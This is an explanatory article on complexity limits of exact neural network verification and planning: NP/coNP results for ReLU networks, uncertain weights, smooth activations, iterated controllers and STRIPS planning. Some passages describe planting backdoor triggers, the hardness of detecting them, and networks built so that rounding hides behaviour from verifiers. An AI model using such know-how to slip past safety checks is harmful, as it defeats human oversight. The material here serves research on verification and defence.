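# Computational complexity limits on exact verification and planning for AI safety

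## What it means to solve a safety problem exactly

Computational complexity theory, which developed in the 1960s, classifies problems by the time and memory that any method of solving them must use. It matters to AI safety because much of what people want to know about an AI system before they rely on it takes the form of a computational problem. An engineer may want to know whether a neural network that steers a car ever returns a command outside the permitted range, or whether a robot can finish its task without entering a state that its designers have ruled out. Researchers in automated planning and formal verification (proving mathematically how a system behaves) write programs to answer such questions. Complexity theory establishes limits on how fast those programs can run if they must always be right. For some precisely stated questions, no such program exists, as Alonzo Church, Alan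 Turing and other founders of the older field of computability theory showed in the 1930s.

### Verification and planning

Verifying a system f means checking whether every input in an allowed set A gives an output in an allowed set B. In symbols, x ∈ A implies f(x) ∈ B. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes this as the usual form of a safety property for neural networks. The most familiar case is adversarial robustness, where A contains every input within a small distance of a given one, such as a photograph, and the network must give them all the same label.

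Planning starts from a description of a world's possible states, the available actions and the starting state. Some states are goals and some are forbidden, and the question is whether any course of action reaches a goal while avoiding the forbidden states. If the effects of actions are predictable, the agent can use a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. If outcomes are random or sensors are unreliable, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed so far. The question is then whether some policy succeeds with high enough probability.

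*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its world: the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of the lab (five values) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would add only ten lines to the description but increase the number of states to 409,600. A safety question might be whether the robot can deliver the coffee without ever being in the lab while holding it.

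### Instances, size and exact solvers

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, and an instance is one of those questions. The problems in this section have yes-or-no answers. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, an instance consists of one network, one specification and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For example, an instance might be whether a classifier of handwritten digits gives the same answer for one image however the image is changed within a given bound.

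The size of an instance is the length of its written description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses two algorithms to show why length is the right measure. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers share a factor in at most about five steps per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for the factors of one number, takes a number of steps that grows with the number itself. A 250-digit binary numeral fits in a few lines of print but can represent a number larger than the age of the universe in the smallest physically meaningful units of time. Euclid's algorithm is polynomial in the length of the input, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of that length, while trial division is exponential.

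An exact solver is an algorithm that gives the correct answer on every instance and always halts. Complexity theorists measure it by its worst case, which is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of size n.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit is active when z is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two units and an output y:

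- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the output y must stay below 0.4. A tester who tries x = −1, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gets the outputs 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and finds no violation. But x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5. That one input proves the network unsafe, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

If the requirement is relaxed so that y need only stay below 0.6, no input violates it. Testing a list of inputs can't prove this, because infinitely many untested inputs lie between them. The proof has to go through the patterns of active and inactive units. If both are inactive, x is below 0 and y is 0. If only h₁ is active, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y equals x. If both are active, x is at least 0.5 and y equals 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. h₂ can't be active alone, because x would have to be both below 0 and at least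 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, and the network is safe.

Two units gave four patterns. A network with k units has up to 2ᵏ patterns, which at 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these patterns may be contradictory, like the last one above, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that whenever a ReLU network violates a specification made of linear inequalities, some violating input can be written down in length polynomial in the size of the instance. That input is a short proof that the network is unsafe. Nobody knows a form of proof that is short for every safe network, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

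### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance and returns "safe" for every safe system. A verifier with both properties is an exact solver for verification.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. In the small network above, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct and takes almost no computation, but it is too loose to show that y stays below 0.6, because it ignores that both units depend on the same x. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. Unsoundness is more dangerous than incompleteness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity,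 2025) points out that a program that searches for violating inputs and returns "safe" when it finds none will never reject a safe system. But the program is unsound, because it can also return "safe" when violating inputs exist.

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer themselves, but a single input can prove a violation. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must therefore supply such an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

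An exact answer is exact only for a mathematical model. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded numbers. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference to build networks in which features of the deployment environment, such as the order of additions, trigger hidden behaviour. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did.

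### The complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on time or memory. **P** is the class of problems that can be solved exactly in polynomial time. For example, Euclid's algorithm determines in polynomial time whether two integers share a factor greater than 1.

**NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Take

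(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r).

Setting p and q to true works, whatever r is. Checking this assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method is guaranteed to find one that works without taking exponential time on some formulas.

**coNP** is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. Whether a formula is false under every assignment is a coNP problem, since one satisfying assignment proves the answer is no. Whether a ReLU network is safe is also a coNP problem, and the reverse question, whether some allowed input breaks the specification, is in NP.

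**PSPACE** is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory, however long they take. For example, suppose two players take turns fixing the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. An algorithm can find out whether the first player has a winning strategy by working through the possible games one at a time and reusing the same memory for each, so it needs only polynomial memory even though the number of games is exponential.

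**EXPTIME** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. An example is whether a given program halts on a given input within k steps. Running the program for k steps settles the question, but k can grow exponentially with its number of digits, and even a thirty-digit k is too many steps to run. **NEXPTIME** is to EXPTIME as NP is to P. Its "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One such problem is whether any input makes a given program halt within k steps.

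Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME contains the ones before it, and coNP, like NP, lies between P and PSPACE. Which of these classes differ is mostly conjecture. Theorems from the 1960s and 1970s, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prove that P differs from EXPTIME and NP from NEXPTIME. So at least one step from P to EXPTIME must lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody has proved which. Researchers widely conjecture that P differs from NP, and that NP differs from both coNP and PSPACE, partly because decades of searching have turned up no fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP.

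### Reductions, hardness and completeness

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Any fast solver for Y would then give a fast solver for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. (The direction is easy to get backwards.)

For instance, 3-SAT reduces to deciding whether a network of points and lines contains m points with no line between any two of them, where m is the number of clauses in the formula. The reduction draws a triangle for each clause and labels its corners with the clause's three entries. Then, for every variable p, it joins each corner labelled p to each corner labelled "not p". A valid choice of m points must take exactly one corner from each triangle and cannot include both p and "not p", so it corresponds to an assignment that makes every clause true. The two instances therefore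 have the same answer, and building the network takes little time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.) In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete. Because reductions can be chained, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem proves that the new problem is NP-hard. Researchers have reduced 3-SAT to the problem of finding a violation in a ReLU network. That problem is NP-complete, so establishing safety is coNP-complete. The two-player formula game is PSPACE-complete, and the k-step halting question is EXPTIME-complete. The k-step halting question therefore provably has no polynomial-time exact solver. For the NP-complete, coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on an unproved separation from P.

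### Intractable and undecidable problems

A problem is intractable if exact solvers for it exist but none is efficient. Checking every pattern of active units solves ReLU verification exactly, for example, but probably no efficient method does. A problem is undecidable if no exact solver exists, however much time is available. The halting question becomes undecidable without the limit k. Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program ever halts.

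Henry Gordon Rice extended this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose some algorithm could always tell whether a program computes squares. To find out whether program a halts on input i, we could write a new program that takes a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n². The new program computes squares exactly when a halts on i, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties.

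Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for all programs, but a particular program may still be verifiable. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program whose only instruction is to return n × n computes squares. Programmers can also attach proofs to their programs or write in restricted languages that make checking possible, and a checker can reject all other programs. However, any fixed proof system that never proves a falsehood will leave some programs unsettled, because otherwise searching through all its proofs would be the general procedure that Rice's theorem excludes. A stronger system may settle those programs but will leave others unsettled. The theorem does not apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, which always finishes after a fixed number of operations.

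### Why the limits apply to every solver

These results are about algorithms, and they apply to humans and machines only through two theses that have strong support but no proof. The first, Church's thesis, is that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can carry out anything that a person or device could do by following fixed rules. The main evidence is that very different definitions of computation, proposed independently, turned out to describe the same functions. The second is that any two reasonable models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a faster chip or a new design does not move a problem into P. Quantum computers are the possible exception, since they could factor numbers in polynomial time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Anyone who thinks human insight escapes these limits has to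 hold that the brain does something no computer could efficiently simulate.

NP-hardness, however, only describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm is right on all instances, but some or even most instances may be easy, and programs for logical satisfiability solve many large practical ones. An approximate answer may also be easy to compute when the exact one is not. The results describe how running time grows as inputs get longer, so they reveal little about small inputs. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless in practice, while one whose time grows as 2 to the power 0.000001n counts as inefficient but would run well on most inputs of practical interest. A restricted class of instances can also be easy when the full problem is hard. For example, Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes only polynomial time for networks with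 a bounded number of ReLU units.

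## Checking a neural network against a specification

Verification is hard when the number of ReLU units is unbounded, because nobody can tell in advance which units an unsafe input would activate. Once the active units are fixed, the network becomes a linear function, since each active unit outputs its weighted sum and each inactive unit outputs 0. Finding an unsafe input then means solving a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms can solve a linear program, or prove that it has no solution, in polynomial time.

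The two-unit network from the previous section must keep its output y below 0.4. If both units are active, then x ≥ 0 and 2x − 1 ≥ 0, and the output is y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The requirement is violated if 1 − x ≥ 0.4. The value x = 0.5 meets all three conditions, so the network is unsafe. In a larger network, each unit with weighted sum z adds the condition z ≥ 0 if the pattern makes it active and z ≤ 0 if inactive.

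This puts the search for a violation in NP. The short proof is the pattern, one bit per unit, and anyone can check it by solving one linear program. If the specification limits the output in several ways, the proof must also include which limit the output breaks.

### How the NP-completeness proof was repaired

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues claimed that finding a violation is NP-complete. To prove membership in NP, they guessed a violating input, ran the network on it and checked the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this proof. An input is a list of real numbers, and some real numbers have no finite description, so the proof needs a limit on the length of the guess, which Katz and colleagues did not give. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing the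 activation pattern instead of the input. In their expanded 2022 version, they also derived the missing limit from the fact that a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length if it has one at all.

The proof of the other half of the claim, NP-hardness, also contained a mistake. It used a reduction from 3-SAT. A formula's variables take only two values, but a network's inputs are continuous, so the reduction has to stop inputs such as 0.3 from producing false solutions. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added a small check that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended only values of x near 0 or 1 to pass, but every x from 0 to 1 does. At x = 2ε, for instance, both terms are 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the check with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals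 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues published a different repair in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the result itself, and they strengthened it. They showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Real networks easily exceed both limits, so restricting a verifier to shallow networks or simple weights does not avoid the worst case.

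### A network that counts satisfied clauses

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT that is short enough to work through by hand, and uses it for a theorem about networks with random noise in their weights. The reduction starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal in a clause has the value x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the variable's negation.

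For a clause whose three entries have the values a, b and c, the network contains four ReLU units:

- max(0, a − ½), max(0, b − ½) and max(0, c − ½), each with weight ⅔ in the output
- max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓), with weight −1 in the output

The network's output is the sum of the contributions from all clauses. Suppose first that every input is 0 or 1 and that k of a clause's entries are true. Each true entry adds ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, for a total of k/3. The fourth unit subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, and nothing if k is 0. So the clause contributes ⅓ if it is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Without the fourth unit, a clause with three true entries would contribute three times as much as a clause with one.

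The reduction also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. Write δ for the distance from an entry's value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. With some algebra, the output becomes

output = (sum over clauses of the smaller of (a + b + c)/3 and ⅓) − ⅓ × (sum of δ over all 3m entries).

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going up to 1. A clause that is true after rounding contributes exactly ⅓ to the first sum, and before rounding it contributed at most that. A clause that is false after rounding contributes 0, although it may have contributed something before. But the entries of such a clause all round to 0, so their values are the same as their distances δ. Whatever they added to the first sum, the second sum took off at least as much. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the largest output over the whole box of inputs is

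(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

The maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. An exact verifier that determines whether the output ever exceeds a threshold between these two numbers therefore also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

For example, three variables p, q and r give eight possible clauses, from (p or q or r) to (not p or not q or not r). If the formula contains all eight, every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Setting all three variables to false, for instance, makes (p or q or r) false and satisfies the other seven. The network's maximum output is therefore 7/3. Replacing (p or q or r) with a second copy of one of the other clauses raises the maximum to 8/3, because setting every variable to false now satisfies all eight clauses. Both networks have 32 ReLUs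 and similar-looking weights, but with a threshold of 5/2, only the first is safe.

The construction penalizes fractional inputs, as the middle of the box shows. If p, q and r are all ½, the first three units of every clause output 0 and the fourth outputs ⅙, so the network's output is −8/6. At every corner of the box, both networks output at least 2.

Three variables have only eight assignments, so this example doesn't need a clever method. Even with random noise in the weights, Soltanalian could find the exact maximum by evaluating at most 8,436 points where three of the relevant planes meet. This is practical because the network has only three inputs, and the number of such points grows steeply with the number of inputs. He also checked his formula against a standard optimiser on 18 random 3-SAT instances, with networks of up to 188 ReLUs, and the results agreed to within rounding error.

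### Questions with one kind of quantifier

Safety has the form "for every allowed input, the output is allowed". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies questions about ReLU networks by their pattern of quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). He relies on a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 about statements that combine linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or" and "not" and put quantifiers in front. Such a statement can describe a ReLU network, because a unit with weighted sum z and output h satisfies "h = z and z ≥ 0, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0". By Sontag's theorem, a question whose quantifiers are all "there is" lies in NP, and one whose quantifiers are all "for every" lies in coNP. This holds for any number of quantified variables.

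The theorem puts an upper limit on the complexity of each question about networks. A particular question might be easier than its pattern allows, so each claim of hardness needs its own reduction. Wurm's reductions use a network that counts satisfied clauses, much like Soltanalian's. Subtracting m − 1 from the count and applying one more ReLU gives a network g, which outputs 1 for at least one input if the formula is satisfiable and 0 for every input otherwise.

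Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. An engineer might check this after compressing a network to fit on a smaller chip. The network g is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding equivalence is coNP-complete.

Monotonicity means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises. Regulators demand it in credit scoring and insurance, where a risk score must not go down when a risk factor goes up. The property must hold for every pair of inputs that differ in this way, so checking it remains in coNP. To show hardness, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and makes the new output max(0, g − t). If g is always 0, this output is 0 for every t, and the network is monotone in t. If g reaches 1 somewhere, the output there falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. Checking monotonicity is therefore coNP-complete.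 Wurm had already proved this for ReLU networks in an earlier paper.

He also places two questions about fairness and privacy in the same class. One is whether changing a protected attribute, such as sex, ever changes the network's classification. The other is whether the output depends at all on inputs that should stay secret. An engineer can answer all of these questions with existing verifiers, after translating them into a form the verifiers accept.

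The secrecy condition is too strict to be useful, because almost any trained network will fail it by a negligible margin. Wurm argues that the version people actually want is harder because it adds a quantifier. This is true of his formal version, which requires every input from one population to have a counterpart in another with nearly the same output. A simpler tolerance would require that changing only the secret inputs never moves the output by more than a fixed amount. This condition still uses only "for every", so it stays in coNP.

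### Backdoors and alternating quantifiers

Some questions mix the two quantifiers. In a version of the earlier formula game where each player moves only once, the first player fixes all of her variables, then the second fixes all of his. The first player can win if there is a choice for her variables that makes the formula true for every choice of his. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, and questions that put "for every" before "there is" make up Π₂ᵖ. Together, these classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first level, each further alternation of quantifiers adds a level, and all the levels lie inside PSPACE. Researchers conjecture that no two levels coincide.

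Someone who controls a network's training data can plant a backdoor. The network then behaves normally except when the input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, which makes it output a class the attacker chose. To detect a backdoor, an inspector has to determine whether some trigger makes the network output that class for every input carrying it. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each value in the patch comes from a finite set, as digital pixel values do.

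As an example of the reduction, suppose the formula is (p or q) and (p or not q), and the patch covers the input for p. The network counts the satisfied clauses and outputs the target class if the count is below 1.5. With the patch at p = 0, no value of q satisfies both clauses, so the network outputs the target class for every q, which makes p = 0 a trigger. With the patch at p = 1, both clauses hold for every q, so the network never outputs the target class. In general, a working trigger is a winning first move in the two-move game.

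Under the standard conjectures, backdoor detection is therefore harder than robustness verification. If a program could use polynomially many calls to an exact robustness verifier to decide whether a network has a backdoor, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a lower level. Existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically for candidate triggers and test each one. By Wurm's theorem, no efficient method of choosing candidates can make such a detector complete.

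The proof depends on the reduction's finite alphabet, which contains only 0 and 1. If the patch could also hold ½, either because the alphabet included it or because any real number was allowed, the attacker could set an input to ½, and Wurm's network would then treat both the variable and its negation as false. For the single clause (p or not p), which is true for p = 0 and for p = 1, ½ is a trigger even though neither 0 nor 1 is. The problem with real-valued triggers is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody knows whether it is as hard as the finite version. Wurm suggests that these intermediate values might explain why detectors that search over continuous values often report triggers that nobody planted, but this is a conjecture from one small formula, without experiments.

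To prove that a network is robust nowhere, an evaluator must show that for every input, some small change alters the classification. This reverses the order of the quantifiers. The problem is in Π₂ᵖ, and whether it is Π₂ᵖ-hard is also open. An adversarial test that succeeds on every sampled input proves the claim only for those inputs.

### Uncertain weights

The weights of a deployed network may differ from the ones its designers verified. Radiation can corrupt memory, an attacker can flip bits, and analog chips store each weight only approximately. An engineer may therefore ask whether some weights within given tolerances and some allowed input together produce a forbidden output. Sontag's theorem does not place this question in NP, even though it has only existential quantifiers, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, which makes the equations nonlinear.

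If a network passes the number 1 through two connections in a row that share one weight w, with no ReLU, its output is w². When w can be any number between 1 and 2, the output equals 2 only if w is the square root of 2, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction or finite decimal. Larger networks can encode systems of polynomial equations, and nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that such systems have solutions.

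Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains every problem that reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. Wurm's reduction starts from an ∃ℝ-complete problem whose constraints all have the form a + b = c or a × b = 1. The network represents each unknown by an uncertain weight. The specification can include the sums directly because it allows linear equations between outputs. For a product a × b = 1, the network uses an extra weight q on two connections, one of which outputs q and the other q × a. The specification then requires the first output to equal b and the second to equal 1.

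The proof uses only units that output their weighted sum unchanged, with no ReLUs. Verifying such a network takes polynomial time when the weights are fixed, so the added difficulty comes entirely from uncertainty in the weights. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerances shrink as any fixed power of the network's size, so tighter manufacturing does not make verification easier in the worst case. Verifiers that treat weights as constants and solve linear programs cannot simply add the weights as variables.

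Wurm notes that his proof requires two connections to share a weight, as they do in convolutional networks. He leaves open the case in which every connection has its own weight and the case in which only one weight is faulty. He also notes that the tolerances must be continuous. If a fault can only change a stored weight to one of finitely many values, the short proof can include the faulty weights along with the pattern of active units, which puts the problem back in NP.

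Wurm's and Soltanalian's papers are 2026 preprints that list no journal or conference, so their new theorems are best treated as unreviewed. Both authors acknowledge substantial help from language models, and Wurm says he checked every proof himself. Sälzer and Lange published their NP-completeness proofs at a conference and then in a journal.

### Rounded numbers

The results so far assume exact arithmetic, and rounding can make verification harder. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved in a 2026 preprint that verification in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness for quantised networks, which store their numbers in a few bits each.

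Rounding leaves only finitely many possible inputs. At a fixed width such as 8 or 32 bits, the search for a violation stays in NP, because a violating input is a short string of bits and running the network once confirms it. The PSPACE complexity presumably comes from instances that state the width as a numeral. A thirty-digit numeral can specify numbers of 10²⁹ bits or more, which are too long to write down as a proof.

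### Smooth activations

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1) or tanh in place of ReLU, so checking them involves the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true if the statements may also use eˣ, and nobody has found the answer.

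Isac and colleagues proved that an exact solver for networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. (NLReLU is the function ln(1 + max(0, x)).) One direction is simple, because anyone can rewrite a sigmoid unit as an equation in eˣ. The other direction has to recover multiplication and the exponential function from networks that only take weighted sums and apply activations. The key step is an identity for x between 0 and 1:

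sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Products can be expressed with logarithms, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and this lets Isac and colleagues express enough of Tarski's problem to settle it.

The proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues had not managed to remove this dependence. The equivalence might therefore fail for networks with only the common smooth activations, and a verification algorithm for them might exist even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. One is already known for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

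The difficulty with smooth activations comes from requiring an exact answer. Isac and colleagues note that if a fixed error is acceptable, computing a network's range of outputs is NP-complete for both ReLU and the usual smooth functions.

### Networks in a loop

A controller for a car or a robot runs many times, and what it does at one step affects its input at the next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies the simplest version, in which a ReLU network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers as its next input. The question is whether some allowed starting point leads to a forbidden region. The preprint shows that such a loop can simulate any Turing machine, even though no layer has more than four units.

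The construction stores the machine's tape of 0s and 1s as a number in base 4, writing the digit 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. This gap lets a ReLU network, which can only compute continuous functions, distinguish the symbols. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the first digit. For the tape 101, this gives 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4 and represents the remaining tape 01. One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, another holds the machine's internal state and the tape to the right, and a third is scratch space.

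The fourth coordinate solves a problem that earlier constructions left open. Verifiers accept allowed regions such as boxes, but almost every point in a box contains digits other than 1 and 3 and so represents no tape. A continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid tape must map them all to the same tape. Bournez and colleagues instead have the network detect invalid digits. When it reads one, the fourth coordinate rises above 0 and never falls back. The forbidden region contains only points where that coordinate is 0, so no violation can occur after the network reads an invalid digit.

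The question's difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps. If the limit is T and the instance writes it as T marks, the problem is NP-complete. If the instance gives T as an ordinary numeral, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, like the previous section's question of whether any input makes a program halt within k steps, so it provably has no polynomial-time exact solver, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because an exact solver would solve the halting problem. Isac and colleagues cite a separate undecidability result for networks that act repeatedly in an environment, so the conclusion does not rest on this unreviewed preprint alone.

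These loops depend on exact real numbers. Every move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so after twenty moves it has grown about a trillion times. In 32-bit arithmetic, the four coordinates together have at most 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the loop must eventually repeat itself and the question is decidable, although no computer could go through all the values. Bournez and colleagues point out that their networks amplify small differences, and they expect the problem to be easier for networks that cannot do so. A designer who wants a controller that can be verified over long runs therefore has a reason to build in that restriction.

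### The classification

The entries below are for ReLU networks with exact arithmetic unless they state otherwise.

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input break the specification? | NP-complete | Only "there is"; the pattern of active units is a short proof |
| Is the network safe? Are two networks equivalent? Is the output monotone? | coNP-complete | Only "for every" |
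| Does some trigger from a finite alphabet always force the target class? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | "There is", then "for every" |
| Does some real-valued trigger do so? | In Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open | Same quantifiers, but intermediate values defeat the known reduction |
| Can weights within continuous tolerances cause a violation? | ∃ℝ-complete | Unknown weights multiply unknown activations |
| Does a network with rounded arithmetic meet a specification about individual bits? | PSPACE-complete | A short numeral can call for very long numbers |
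| Is a network with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units safe? | Decidability unknown | Equivalent to Tarski's question about eˣ |
| Does a loop reach a forbidden region within T steps, with T spelled out in marks? | NP-complete | A short starting point and a short run prove it |
| The same, with T as a numeral? | NEXPTIME-complete | The run can be exponentially long |
| The same, with no limit on steps? | Undecidable | The loop can simulate any Turing machine |

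## Planning under safety constraints

The loops at the end of the previous section apply one fixed network at every step, whereas a planner chooses among several actions. The simplest version of the planner's task, classical planning, assumes that every action has one predictable outcome and that the planner knows the starting state.

Most complexity results use the STRIPS format, named after an early planning program at the Stanford Research Institute. An instance consists of n true-or-false facts, a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. For the office robot from the first section, "get coffee" has the precondition that the robot is in the coffee room and the effect that it is holding coffee.

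### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. His proof that polynomial memory is enough uses the fact that a shortest plan never repeats a state, so with n facts it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, an algorithm can try every possible midpoint M and use the same method to check whether at most N/2 steps lead from S to M and at most N/2 from M to T. Halving 2ⁿ down to a single step takes n rounds, so the algorithm stores only about n midpoints at a time. With 40 facts, that is about 40 midpoints of 40 bits each. However, the algorithm is impractically slow because it may try 2⁴⁰ midpoints in every round.

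To show that planning is hard, Bylander turns any Turing machine with polynomial memory into a planning instance. The facts record the symbol in each memory cell, the position of the machine's head and its internal state. The actions carry out the machine's steps, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. Each step needs only three actions, none with more than two preconditions or two effects, so limiting actions to that size does not make planning easier.

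If the plan can have at most polynomially many steps, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a plan that short can be checked quickly by working through its actions. Bylander's reduction from 3-SAT shows that it is NP-hard. For each variable p, one action marks p as true if it isn't already marked false, and another marks p as false if it isn't already marked true. For each literal in a clause, a further action marks the clause as satisfied if the variable has the right mark. The goal is to mark every clause as satisfied. No action removes a mark, so a shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are possible marks. If the step limit is instead a number written in the input, it can be exponentially large, and the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

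### A plan with a trillion steps

Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, describe a planning instance that counts in binary. It has n switches, all off at the start, and the goal is to turn them all on. There is one action for each switch. It requires that the switch is off and all lower switches are on, and it turns that switch on and the lower ones off. With three switches, the states run through

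000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111.

In every state before the last, the only possible action is the one for the lowest switch that is off. The only plan therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 40 switches, that is 1,099,511,627,775 steps, although the instance lists only 40 actions. A computer that writes a million actions per second would take almost 13 days to write the plan out. For 80 switches, a computer a thousand times faster would need about 38 million years.

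No solver that has to output the whole plan can avoid this work. But the counter obviously has a plan, and a one-line rule generates it by always taking the only action available. Bäckström and Jonsson asked whether a short program can always replace a long plan in this way. They proved that P would equal NP if one algorithm could output a plan for every solvable instance with only polynomial time between consecutive actions.

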